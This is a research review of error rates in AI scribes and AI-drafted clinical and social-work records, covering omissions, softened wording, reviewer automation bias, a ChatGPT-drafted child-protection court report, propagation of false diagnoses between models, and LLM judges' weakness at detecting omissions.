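In three earlier audits, omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. In the census they made up 23.1%.

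In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) turned 11 real appointments into scripts. Junior doctors read the doctor's part aloud to one of two commercial AI scribes, then checked the draft note for errors. They found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 notes.

In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) gave ChatGPT-4 the transcripts of 14 simulated appointments with a one-line request for a note. Two experts had listed the facts that each note should contain. ChatGPT-4 made an average of 23.6 errors per case, but this figure is mainly of historical interest because the model is long out of date and was not a commercial scribe. The team asked for three drafts of each note, and only 53% of the facts were correct in all three, so a doctor could not have learned where to expect mistakes.

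Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played recordings of the same 14 appointments to five digital scribes and checked the notes against the same lists of key facts. On average, 26.3% of these facts were missing or wrong. The four commercial products averaged between 16.7% and 23.3%, while a free one, which also wrote the shortest notes, averaged 46.1%.

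| Count | Notes from | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Two scribes | 83% and 54% |
| Kernberg and colleagues | ChatGPT-4, working from transcripts | 86.3% |
| Anderson and colleagues | Five scribes | 76.3% |
| Fox and colleagues | Three scribes | 23.1% |

The three audits are not fully independent. Two of them use the same appointments and marking lists, and Anderson's team shared members with the teams behind both earlier audits. Marking lists also favour finding omissions, because they start from what the note should contain and count every gap as an error. The census had the opposite bias, because its models rejected most omissions as defensible. Fox and colleagues also found in a companion study that models are poor at detecting omissions. The true share of omissions is probably well above 23%, although it also differs between products. Biro's team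 used the same method on two scribes and found shares 29 percentage points apart.

Anderson's results also suggest that many omissions are avoidable. Only 4.3% of the key facts were missed or misreported by all five scribes, and 35.8% were reported correctly by all five. For the remaining 60%, at least one scribe succeeded where another failed. Only about a fifth of the speech recognition errors in the transcripts reached the notes.

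Anderson's team graded one error, a case of softened wording, as potentially fatal. A doctor treating pneumonia with sepsis had decided to admit the patient immediately and give an intravenous antibiotic. In the free scribe's note, the doctor would consider admission and would start antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection.

### From 1.5% of sentences to a third of notes

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure. Dominic Pimenta's company, Tortus AI, led the study. All the authors worked there, and the prompts they tested included those from its note-writing product. They ran 18 experiments with GPT-4, each on 25 consultations, which produced 450 notes. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript for relevant information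 missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

The headline rates are 1.47% for hallucinations and 3.45% for omissions. These percentages have different denominators, because the hallucination rate is a share of the sentences in the notes, while the omission rate is a share of the sentences in the much longer transcripts. The same data give very different impressions in other units:

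| Unit | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences | 191 of 12,999 (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 (3.45%) |
| Average per note | 0.42 | 3.80 |
| Share of all errors | 10% | 90% |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Average major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Going by the headline rates, omissions seem a little over twice as common as hallucinations. By count, they are nine times as common.

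A low rate per sentence can also mean a high rate per note. The average note had 28.9 sentences. If each had a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, independently of the others, the share of notes with at least one would be

$$1-(1-0.0147)^{28.9} \approx 35\%$$

The real share of notes with a hallucination was probably lower because the errors clustered, with 54 of the 191 hallucinations coming from one experiment on 25 notes. Still, a supplier could accurately advertise "98.5% of sentences free of hallucinations" for a tool that produces hallucinations in a third of its notes.

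This is why the rates in medical summaries seem so inconsistent. Published hallucination rates run from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies. The Medical Republic's *The 10% nobody is counting* describes a Birmingham conference panel that reported that a scribe piloted in 55 British practices got things wrong "roughly one time in ten". If that means one note in ten, the scribe did better than those in the census. If it means one sentence in ten, about 95% of notes as long as Asgari's would contain an error.

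Studies that use the same unit can find similar rates. For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors assessed 356 drafts from their own appointments with real patients and reported accidental omissions in 18%. In the census, 15.4% of notes had an omission. The similarity may be partly luck, since the doctors could report only what they remembered and the census models rejected most candidate omissions.

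### Which errors do more harm

Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. By this test, 44% of the hallucinations and 16.7% of the omissions were major. They concluded that hallucinations were more likely to lead to harm. This is true of individual errors, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. Omissions were also involved in 9 of the 13 errors in Anderson's results that had potential for severe harm or death.

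Better prompts helped a good deal. The most successful changes included telling the model to record important negatives, such as the absence of a fever, and to put only physical signs under the examination heading. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10 between two of the experiments. Having the model list the facts before writing made the notes much worse, with 47 major omissions and 25 major hallucinations, though that result may not hold for newer models.

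One version of the prompt produced no major omissions in 25 notes, but the true rate could still be as high as 11% of notes. The company had also refined its prompts on the same kind of consultation that it used to test them. Asgari and colleagues describe their best results as better than published rates for human notes, but those rates came from another study with different reviewers. In their own direct comparison, clinicians who wrote notes from the transcripts had slightly more hallucinations than the model but fewer omissions.

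### Errors that patients found

Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) explains that the patient watchdog began its research after people told local branches that scribes were causing errors in their medical records. Stanciuc reports that one scribe dropped the word "null" from the test result "null demyelination", which means no sign of damage to the protective coating around the nerves. The omission turned a reassuring result into evidence of a serious condition. Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one.

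Patients often noticed these errors themselves, so the errors had already got past any check by a clinician. Their reports can't show how common such errors are, and neither can the interviews with social workers or the YouGov poll of 4,039 adults that Healthwatch also commissioned.

Clinicians sometimes catch the error. In BJGP Life's *the double edged sword ai scribes in an overstretched nhs*, a GP describes a draft note in which the GP was recorded as telling a patient to "continue their Prozac", although nobody had mentioned this antidepressant. It was not in the transcript either, so the drafting model must have added it. If the GP had missed it, a social worker reading the record later could have concluded that the patient had a history of depression.

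That anecdote is closer to social work than most of the medical counts are. None of the census's 17 groups of errors concerns suicide or self-harm, so it gives no estimate of how often scribes invent suicidal thoughts, as one did in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study, or leave out real ones.

### What applies to social work

The kinds of error carry over better than the rates do. Several from the census have plausible equivalents in a note of a home visit:

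| Error in the census | Invented equivalent after a home visit |
|---|---|
| A caller's description of a rash becomes an examination finding | A mother's remark that her baby is content becomes the worker's observation |
| A heart tracing that reception still had to arrange becomes one done that day | "I'll ring the GP" becomes "GP contacted" |
| A grandmother's cancer becomes the mother's | A grandfather's conviction becomes the father's |
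| A thumb splint that the clinician suggested and at once withdrew becomes treatment given | A safety plan that the family turned down becomes one they agreed to |

People make such mistakes too. The discharge summary recorded a home visit to Victoria Climbié that never took place, which is the same kind of error as the heart tracing.

Severity grades transfer less easily to child protection. The census models rated only 2 of 44 invented calendar dates as highly important, and the 24.8% figure excludes invented dates. In child protection, the date of an injury can show who was looking after the child at the time. But errors in drug names and doses, which are prominent in the medical counts, would matter less often to a social worker.

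Error rates in social work could be higher or lower. Anderson's simulated appointments lasted 13 minutes on average, while a social work assessment can take an hour. At Asgari's rate per sentence, doubling the length of a note would raise the chance of at least one hallucination from 35% to about 58%. Untidy speech may also increase errors. In the census, 43.4% of notes from recorded British consultations contained an error, compared with 17% from the team's own scenarios. Home visits can also involve several speakers, a television and an interpreter. *Ambient scribe in general practice* found that summaries were worse when patients switched between languages.

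In the same study, the scribe often failed to summarise the physical examination because the GP had not described it aloud in enough detail, and the GP then had to add the findings by hand. Social workers will recognise this problem. A camera could help in some settings. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that a scribe given video of simulated conversations about patients' medicines omitted only 10 of 2,160 pieces of information. Filming inside a family's home would be far more intrusive than filming medicine packets, and could make people less willing to talk.

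MDLinx's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences* describes the Edinburgh researchers' review of 27 articles, which found that patients may hesitate to mention domestic abuse, drug use or mental health problems when they know an AI tool is recording them. If a mother does not mention her partner's violence because of the recording, the note can match the transcript perfectly, and none of these methods would count an error.

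## Whether human readers catch the errors and whether decisions change

The error counts for clinical notes come from uncorrected drafts. Councils, the Home Office, DBS and police forces all give much the same response to such figures, which is that a trained person reviews the draft or reads the original material and then makes the decision. If the review works, a fabricated sentence takes a few seconds to remove and harms nobody.

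For that to hold, the reviewer has to read the draft closely, have the source or a fresh memory of it, notice the error, and correct it before anyone relies on the record. A failure at any step lets the error through, so the share of errors that review removes is a product:

$$P(\text{corrected}) = P(\text{reads closely}) \times P(\text{has source}) \times P(\text{notices}) \times P(\text{corrects in time})$$

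Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If each of the four steps worked 80% of the time, a figure invented for illustration, reviewers would correct $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$ of the errors. A review process can therefore work fairly well at every step and still leave most errors uncorrected.

### How many errors reviewers find

Some social workers spend two minutes on a draft. Clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, according to *For the record*, a review of voice tools in dentistry and wider healthcare. That is too little time to read the full transcript of even a 15-minute appointment, so those clinicians must have relied largely on memory or on whatever looked wrong in the draft.

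In a planted-error test, researchers put known errors into drafts and count how many the reviewers find. Biro and colleagues, who also ran one of the scribe audits, published one in 2025 in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. According to a study of automated checking by Fox and colleagues, the doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. The doctors caught omissions at about the same rate as objective errors.

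That second result is surprising, because many researchers expect omissions to be harder to spot. *For the record* suggests this, and *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a study of a summary tool in a multi-hospital system, concludes it. The type of document may explain the difference. A message to a patient usually answers a question, so a doctor who has just read the question knows what the answer should contain. The omission of a bruise from a home visit note is not obvious, because the note doesn't answer a question that the reader can check it against.

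Doctors can also ignore a drafted message and write their own. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs to show that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts. An error in a discarded draft harms nobody, so tests that make people work from every draft may overstate the danger for messages. These tests are a better guide for case notes, because a social worker who has recorded a visit has to file a note, and using the draft is the quickest way to do that.

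The number of errors was known in Biro's test, but it is unknown in ordinary use. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's preprint by Bergman and colleagues (2026), in which unaided clinicians found an error in 6.2% of AI notes and an automated reviewer found one in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was right every time, the clinicians missed about three-quarters of the faulty notes, which would be close to Biro's result. But some of its extra findings may have been false alarms or trivial, and the census of scribe errors showed that such counts depend heavily on the reviewer's instructions.

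The best evidence in favour of human review comes from speech recognition. *For the record* cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Similar results on every AI draft would remove much of the worry about them, but reviewers may miss more of a language model's mistakes because these are usually grammatical and plausible. Speech recognition errors are often obvious, like the "gibberish" in social workers' transcripts.

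### Reviewing with the source on the screen

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, came much closer to ideal conditions. Three clinicians completed 75 reviews of AI summaries of medical conversations and hospital records. They had the source in front of them, and their task was to highlight any important content the summary had left out and then edit the summary. Each review took a little over 11 minutes.

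Without help, the three clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions, even though they had the source, time and an explicit instruction to look for missing facts. Three people are too few to give a reliable rate for clinicians in general, but most case notes are likely to get a much less thorough check.

Some of those misses were probably disagreements about what matters. GPT-5 had listed the omissions, using a human-written summary as its guide. Two clinicians who marked a sample of the documents themselves did not fully agree with GPT-5's list or with each other. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians independently judged 250 possible omissions from 25 AI summaries of hospital stays. At least one clinician considered 141 of these clinically meaningful, but both did for only about half of those (71).

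Reviewers who notice a gap but think it trivial need different help from reviewers who miss it. Written rules can establish in advance whether some details are trivial. Surrey's bruising procedure, for example, does not let a social worker decide that a bruise on an immobile baby is too small to mention.

In about half of their reviews, Bedi's clinicians also saw flags from software that marked passages the summary had probably omitted. With the flags, they highlighted 60.3% of omissions themselves, an increase that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The figure is 79.0% if it includes every omission the software flagged, whether or not the clinician acted on it. Clinicians highlighted only 52.2% of the flagged passages, though some of those flags were presumably wrong.

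In the study by Bedi and colleagues, editing reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without the software's flags, according to an automated check. Clinicians also edited fabricated sentences at similar rates whether or not the software had flagged them. Reviewers may not correct an error even when it is pointed out, so a count of the errors they saw would overstate the number they fixed. Bedi and colleagues did not have clinicians score the final summaries, and a larger study might find a benefit from the flags.

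### Agreeing with a machine against the evidence

People can also defer to a computer even when they can see all the evidence, a tendency known as automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each image had a suggested rating beside it, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

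| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The wrong suggestions changed how these radiologists themselves read the images in front of them. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. A rule like requiring caseworkers to have the source available would not have protected these radiologists, because they already had the images.

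A suggested rating is more direct than a note because it tells the reader what to conclude. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were also wrong, an error rate no council would knowingly accept from a scribe. But the initial run of correct answers closely resembles practice. A social worker whose scribe has produced forty good notes has some reason to trust the forty-first, which may omit a bruise. Fluent prose might increase this trust further. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible, but the studies it covers did not test it directly.

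### When a summary changes what readers think

Evidence that reviewers miss errors doesn't establish that decisions change. A social worker can believe a note that gives the wrong day for a clinic appointment and still judge the child's safety as she would have otherwise. Even if an error changes her judgment, the outcome can stay the same, because a manager or court may decide on other grounds, or a fixed rule may apply.

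The clearest demonstration that an AI summary can shift a judgment comes from a shopping study at the University of California San Diego, in which 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, against 52% for readers of the originals, according to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*. The university's own account, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, calls this "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, so readers of the summaries were about 62% more likely to say they would buy.

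The size of the effect depends heavily on how the researchers chose their examples. According to MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased*, they looked for extreme cases, such as clearly negative reviews that the summary had made positive. Most summaries don't change the source that much. The paper itself, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* by Alessa, Somane and colleagues, reports that models changed the sentiment of the source in 26.42% of cases. Even if every one of those changes made a product more attractive and had the full 32-point effect, and the other summaries had none, the average effect would be about 8 points.

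Still, this is evidence from human readers on whether milder wording changes how people respond, which Rickman's study of care summaries left open. The stakes were low, since a bad choice would cost only the price of a headlamp. Social workers may be harder to sway, because they are trained to distrust reassuring accounts and have to justify their decisions. But they may also be tired and reading about a family they have never met, which could make them easier to sway.

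By contrast, *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) found no statistically significant difference in physicians' accuracy when they had an AI summary as well as the health record. Eight physicians answered a 19-item questionnaire about each of eight patients with heart failure, using only the record for some patients and the record with an AI summary for others. Accuracy was 88.1% with the record alone and 86.7% with the summary added (p = 0.42).

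When the physicians had a summary, they relied on it exclusively for 69.5% of the questions, and they were about as accurate on those questions as when they used only the record. They trusted the summary selectively, using it alone for 82.7% of questions about past heart procedures but only 27.6% of those about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common class of heart drug.

These summaries did no measurable harm because specialists had specified in advance which facts about heart failure each one should contain, the questions were about the same subject, and references led back to the original notes. A tool that summarises whatever comes up in a family's home has no such list of required facts, although a council could write one for the facts that its risk decisions depend on.

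The study was also small. With about 30 questionnaires in each group, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy is

$$-1.4 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{7.7^2}{29}+\frac{8.0^2}{30}} \approx -1.4 \pm 4.0$$

percentage points. At the low end, physicians with a summary would get one more answer wrong in every 19. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the same eight people answered all the questionnaires. Verma and colleagues did not plant errors in the summaries either, so they could not test what a physician does when the summary omits the one fact that matters. And the questionnaire asked what was in the record. It did not ask the physicians to decide on treatment.

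The time savings were also less clear than the users thought. Seven of the eight physicians said the summaries would save them time, but questionnaires took 9.45 minutes with a summary and 10.30 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who relied on the summary most finished faster. That gives staff a reason to stop opening the record, and a manager can learn little from the null result about what would happen if they did.

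The Home Office's asylum pilot did examine actual decisions and found no difference, but only after specialists had removed the faulty summaries.

### A doll in a court report

No study appears to have tracked an AI drafting error through to a real social work decision. The nearest evidence is a single case in Victoria, Australia, described in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) by OVIC, the state's information commissioner. OVIC was investigating a possible breach of privacy law, so the effect on the child's case was only part of its inquiry.

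The case concerned a young child whose parents were charged with sexual offences, though not against the child. The state's child protection service judged the risk unacceptable, and the Children's Court made interim orders removing the child from the parents' care. A worker then used ChatGPT to help draft a Protection Application Report, the document in which the service sets out the risks for the court.

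One passage of the report stated that the father had used a child's doll for sexual purposes. A later paragraph listed the same doll among the parents' strengths, because they had provided "age-appropriate toys". The department that runs the service told OVIC that the wording of that whole paragraph was overly positive. The paragraph reduced sexual and violent behaviour to "alleged misconduct" and credited the parents with care and support. This softening is especially dangerous because the report still included the doll but presented it as a reason to think the child was safe.

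The worker said they normally checked and modified ChatGPT's text. The team manager then reviewed and signed off the report, and the service submitted it to the court. About a week later, on the day of a further hearing, one of the department's lawyers read it and noticed the odd language and the weak assessment of risk. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one.

The worker and the manager could have caught this mistake without the source, because the two contradictory passages about the doll were in the same document. They either did not read it closely or did not notice the contradiction. A second reviewer catches fewer additional errors than people tend to assume. If two reviewers each independently caught a third of the errors, 44% would still get past both. The share would probably be higher if the manager trusted the worker's check, because the two reviews would not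 be independent.

OVIC concluded that the faulty report did not change the decisions of the child protection service or the court. This is weak evidence about other cases, because the service had reached its view of the risk before the worker drafted the report, and the child was already out of the home. If similar errors had appeared in the first note on an unknown family, there would have been no earlier judgment to outweigh them.

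The lawyer first became suspicious because of the style. Other passages had American spelling and sentences that made no sense. In Dumfries and Galloway, managers check that records don't look as though AI wrote them, which would remove these clues. A softened assessment in ordinary council English would have been harder to catch, and current models are much better at writing one than ChatGPT was in 2023.

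The department then reviewed all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled in a year. It found signs of ChatGPT in court reports, case notes, case plans and risk assessments from 100 of them. One document praised a carer's "unwavering dedication to the child's wellbeing". The reviewers thought none of these documents had distorted the assessment of risk as badly as the first report, and OVIC agreed after reading nine examples.

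This is not an error rate. The reviewers could not see what staff had typed into ChatGPT or what it had produced, and they sometimes disagreed about whether a bad passage came from the software or from the unit's generally weak practice. They also searched for visible features, such as inflated language, which would not have revealed an injury that ChatGPT had left out.

### How an error survives on file

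After the review, an error can spread without anyone making a new mistake. Suppose the hardened phrase "bruise from the cot bars" gets into the note of the invented home visit. A colleague pastes it into the chronology, and another copies it from there into an assessment. A reader who finds the same cause in three documents could reasonably take this as confirmation, although all three rely on one remark that the mother made without any certainty. Dempster's letter about scabies gained authority in a similar way as it moved between two councils.

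Increasingly, the next reader of a case record is another model. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested this using the records of 300 hospital admissions from before language models wrote any notes. They had a model reword a passage in one of a patient's notes, then add a possible diagnosis that appeared nowhere else in the record. A second model read each version of the full record and wrote the discharge summary's account of the hospital stay.

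Because the two versions differed only in the added diagnosis, the researchers could measure how often it spread. Let $m(x)$ equal 1 if the summary of record $x$ mentions the diagnosis and 0 if it does not. With $x_i$ as the reworded record of patient $i$ and $x_i^+$ as the version with the addition, the propagation rate over $N$ patients is

$$\pi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m(x_i^+)\,\bigl[1 - m(x_i)\bigr]$$

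The second factor excludes cases in which the model would have mentioned the diagnosis anyway. For the main model tested, the rate was 24.6% when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness and 16.1% when it rarely does. Across five other models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The usual scores for summary quality barely changed, so a hospital that monitored only those scores would not have detected the problem.

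The models nearly always kept the diagnosis as a possibility and presented it as confirmed in at most 0.6% of pairs. They made uncertain wording more certain less often than Du and colleagues found in handover summaries, but even a possible diagnosis can lead to tests or treatment. A clinician on the team reviewed 24 of the additions and judged 14 to be unsupported. Seven of those 14 reached the new summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to prompt unnecessary investigation or change the patient's care. This is one clinician's prediction, and nobody acted on the summaries.

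At a rate of about a quarter, most summaries omit the false diagnosis. But the faulty note stays on file, so each new summary could repeat it. If four later summaries each had an independent 24.6% chance of including the diagnosis, the chance that at least one did would be $1-(1-0.246)^4 \approx 68\%$. The real figure is probably lower, because a model that ignores a diagnosis once is likely to ignore it again in the same record. Once a summary includes the diagnosis, the next reader finds it in both the note and the summary.

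Liu and colleagues also inserted AI-written summaries of earlier notes into the record until they made up half of the text, then had a model summarise the whole. An LLM judge rated the results 0.47 points lower for accuracy, on a five-point scale, than when the inserted text was copied from human notes. The researchers call the effect modest. Having a model reword the copied notes made no difference, which suggests that the content of the AI summaries lowered accuracy, not their style.

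Copied text did little damage in that experiment, but the researchers copied genuine notes without adding errors. The original notes also stayed in the record, so a later model could still find a fact that an inserted summary had omitted. Once the supplier deletes the recording and transcript of a home visit, a later model can't use them to find what the drafted record left out.

Risk scores can make an error in a note harder to spot. A screening system might give a family three points for an unexplained injury to a baby and one point for an adult who has recently moved in, and send a worker within a day if the total reaches four. The transcript of the invented visit would score four points. A note with "bruise from the cot bars" would score one, because the injury now has an explanation. Anyone who checks the sum will find it correct, and a manager who sees only the total cannot tell which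 sentence it depended on. If the mother later tells someone that she never knew the cause, a worker can correct the note in a minute, but the chronology, the assessment and the score will stay wrong until someone finds and changes each of them.

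## Automated checks and the omissions they miss

Most agencies do not have enough staff time to compare every draft with its source, so suppliers and researchers increasingly use software to do it. A program can process a transcript in seconds, so an agency can check every AI-drafted note. Whether the program can detect an omission, such as a bruise left out of the note, depends largely on whether it starts from the source or the draft. The automated checks in the DBS tool, for example, start from the summary and test only what it contains, so they cannot detect what it leaves out.

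### Starting from the draft or from the source

The oldest automatic scores count shared words. ROUGE, from 2004, measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person, and BERTScore, from 2019, makes a similar comparison using words of related meaning. Neither compares the summary with the source. "He can roll" and "he cannot roll" share most of their words, so a summary that confuses the two can still score well on both.

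Entailment tests use a model trained to detect whether one text implies another. SummaC, from 2022, compares each sentence of the summary with the sentences of the source. A draft containing "The GP has examined the bruise" scores lower because no sentence in the transcript implies it.

Question-answering methods generate questions from one text and look for the answers in the other. Questions drawn from the draft ("Who examined the bruise?") expose fabrications, while questions drawn from the transcript ("What is on the baby's cheek?") expose omissions. QuestEval (2021) uses both kinds of question.

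Other methods split a text into single facts and check each one. FActScore (2023) splits the draft, so it measures precision. A method that splits the source and looks for each fact in the draft measures coverage.

Most evaluators now use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the source and the draft and reports problems. With one prompt, it replaces several specialised models, and it handles paraphrase much better. Entailment models are now used mainly as a cheap option for organisations that want to keep records on their own computers. When Bedi and colleagues tried entailment models on medical summaries, the models had to flag more sentences than GPT-5-mini did to meet the same safety target.

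| Check | Starts from | Can it find an invented GP examination? | Can it find a missing bruise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | A human-written note | Barely | Barely, and only if the human note has the bruise |
| Entailment, as usually run | The draft | Yes | No |
| Questions from the draft | The draft | Yes | No |
| Questions from the source | The source | No | Yes, if one of them is about the bruise |
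| Draft split into facts | The draft | Yes | No |
| Source split into facts | The source | No | Yes, if the list includes the bruise |
| LLM judge | Both | Usually | In principle |

### MED-OMIT's weighted count

*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) describes an early check that starts from the source, a conversation between a doctor and a patient. GPT-4 listed the facts in the conversation, marked those the summary left out, and graded each omitted fact as critical (1 point), important (0.5) or other (0.1). In a summary about a tired, dizzy woman, omitting her low haemoglobin scored 1 point and omitting her trip to Vermont scored 0.1. But if the doctor suspected Lyme disease, which ticks spread there, the trip might matter more than anything else she said.

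To protect such facts, MED-OMIT adds a score for uniqueness. GPT-4 lists the possible diagnoses and groups the facts that point to the same underlying process. A fact in a group $S$ scores $1/|S|$, so a fact with no companions scores 1. The penalty for a summary is

$$\sum_{f \text{ omitted}} \max\left(i_f,\; u_f^0, \dots, u_f^k\right)$$

where $i_f$ is the fact's importance and the $u_f$ are its uniqueness scores.

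In the invented home visit, the baby's feeding and weight both suggest that he is thriving. Each would score 1/2 for uniqueness, because a reader who lost one would still have the other. The bruise is the only sign of a possible injury, so it would score 1. Because the formula takes the maximum, the bruise would keep that score even if a careless grader had marked it "other".

Three doctors reviewed 330 of GPT-4's judgments. They agreed with it 80% of the time on whether the summary had omitted a fact, and 89.3% of the time on how important the fact was. The second figure may overstate agreement, because the doctors apparently saw GPT-4's grade and could leave it unchanged.

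Schumacher and colleagues found that ROUGE and BERTScore fell slightly as omissions rose in GPT-3.5's summaries, but they found no significant correlation in GPT-4's. Both models are now out of date, though the result explains why researchers moved on from counting shared words. Anyone who used those scores to choose between two capable tools would have learned almost nothing about what each one left out.

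MED-OMIT also counts a fact as omitted if any part of it is missing, such as "severe" from "severe pain". This rule would catch some softened wording that a more lenient checker would miss.

### Human notes as an answer key

Testing an omission check requires notes with known gaps. Fox and colleagues built a set of such notes for *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, released in August 2026. They first audited 98 clinicians' notes from two public collections, instead of assuming the notes were complete and counting whatever a machine's draft lacked. Every note differed materially from its transcript.

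The 53 British notes averaged 10.7 material discrepancies each, and the 45 American ones averaged 7.1. The British notes had 1,030 discrepancies in total, material or not, of which 574 were missing facts and 107 were doubts the clinician had written down as certainties. The British notes were meant to be terse, and the auditor was a language model applying a strict standard. Another auditor might have passed a few of them, so the number of discrepancies per note is more informative than the 100% failure rate.

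The British clinicians' notes omitted 310 material facts, about six per note. Victoria Climbié's hospital notes had the same fault. If the British notes were used as the standard for scoring AI tools, tools that omitted the same facts as the clinicians would score higher.

### Notes with one known error

The team instead took its answer key from the transcripts. Most of the omission pairs came out of this process:

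1. A model listed the facts in a transcript without seeing any note, and three further model checks tested the list. On 27 consultations that the team had written itself, this method recovered 646 of the 650 facts that the human authors had listed.
2. A model corrected the clinician's note until it matched the list. This took an average of 19 edits for a British note and 16 for an American one, and 17 of the 98 notes still failed the strictest check.
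3. A model mapped every place where the corrected note stated each fact.
4. Software deleted one fact, leaving the rest of the note as it was.
5. Models from two different companies checked the result, and the team discarded any pair that failed.

Deleting a fact from a clinical note was surprisingly hard because 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely passed the checks. In many of the others, the fact remained somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

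The finished set has 500 pairs, each with an intact note and a copy containing one error. The error is an omission in 298 pairs and an added or altered statement in the other 202. The main test excluded five omission pairs because they came from consultations the team had used to develop prompts. It used the remaining 293 omissions, the 202 additions and alterations, and 112 intact notes. Two models graded the severity of each newly built omission against a written rubric, and the lower grade applied when they disagreed.

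### A note with its twin and a note alone

The researchers then used eight LLM judges to check the notes, all running on the same GPT model. The judges differed in whether they were prompted to check only that the transcript supported the note or also whether anything important was missing, whether they answered yes or no or gave a score out of ten, and whether the result came from one answer or eight combined.

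One way to score a judge is to show it both notes in a pair, separately, and see whether it rates the flawed one lower:

$$\text{paired score} = \frac{\text{pairs with the flawed note rated lower} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{ties}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Guessing gives 0.5. On added or altered content the eight judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94. On omissions they scored between 0.50 and 0.63.

Even 0.63 overstates how useful the best judge would be, because an agency never has an intact version of the same note for comparison. The judge must flag or pass each note on its own, so its usefulness depends on how many flawed notes it flags and how many intact notes it flags by mistake.

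| Question and form of answer | Paired score, added or altered | Paired score, omissions | Flagged, with an omission | Flagged, intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported? Yes or no, asked once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Supported and complete? Yes or no, asked once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Supported and complete? Score, asked once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Supported and complete? Score, asked eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

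The judge in the second row appears to find 40% of the omissions, but it also flags nearly a third of the intact notes, so staff would soon learn to ignore it. The judge in the last row ranks pairs best, but it flags notes with an omission hardly more often than intact ones.

The additions and alterations were built in an earlier round, so they might have been easier for unrelated reasons. But the gap grew slightly when Fox and colleagues counted only the newly built omissions.

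### Why rewording and voting failed

Asking the judge whether anything is missing makes it flag more notes, both flawed and intact. From the first row of the table to the second, the share flagged rises by about 31 percentage points for flawed notes and 23 for intact ones.

Voting has a similar weakness. When the scoring judge answered once, it ranked 27% of omission pairs correctly, tied on 63% and ranked 10% the wrong way round. Averaging eight answers cut ties to 41% and raised correct rankings to 43%, but it also raised wrong rankings to 16%.

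Explicitly asking a judge to report omissions did improve detection. The researchers' company had a judge in commercial use, and its prompt included the instruction that omissions "are NOT errors". Deleting that instruction lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised it to 25.6%, while false alarms stayed at 12.1% of intact notes, which is still high.

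The team also tried GEPA, a program that rewrites a prompt, tests the new version and keeps it if it scores better. GEPA's best prompt for one checker scored 5.2 points higher than the original on the 20 consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 new ones.

These failures probably occur because an omission leaves the judge no sentence to check against the transcript. When the record contains a questionable examination finding, the judge can search the transcript for support.

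*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found the same difficulty in a much simpler task. It gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, averaged 71.2% on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Three models also had to find lines from *Harry Potter* inserted into poems. They scored about 99.5% on that task, but between 30% and 74% at finding lines removed from poems.

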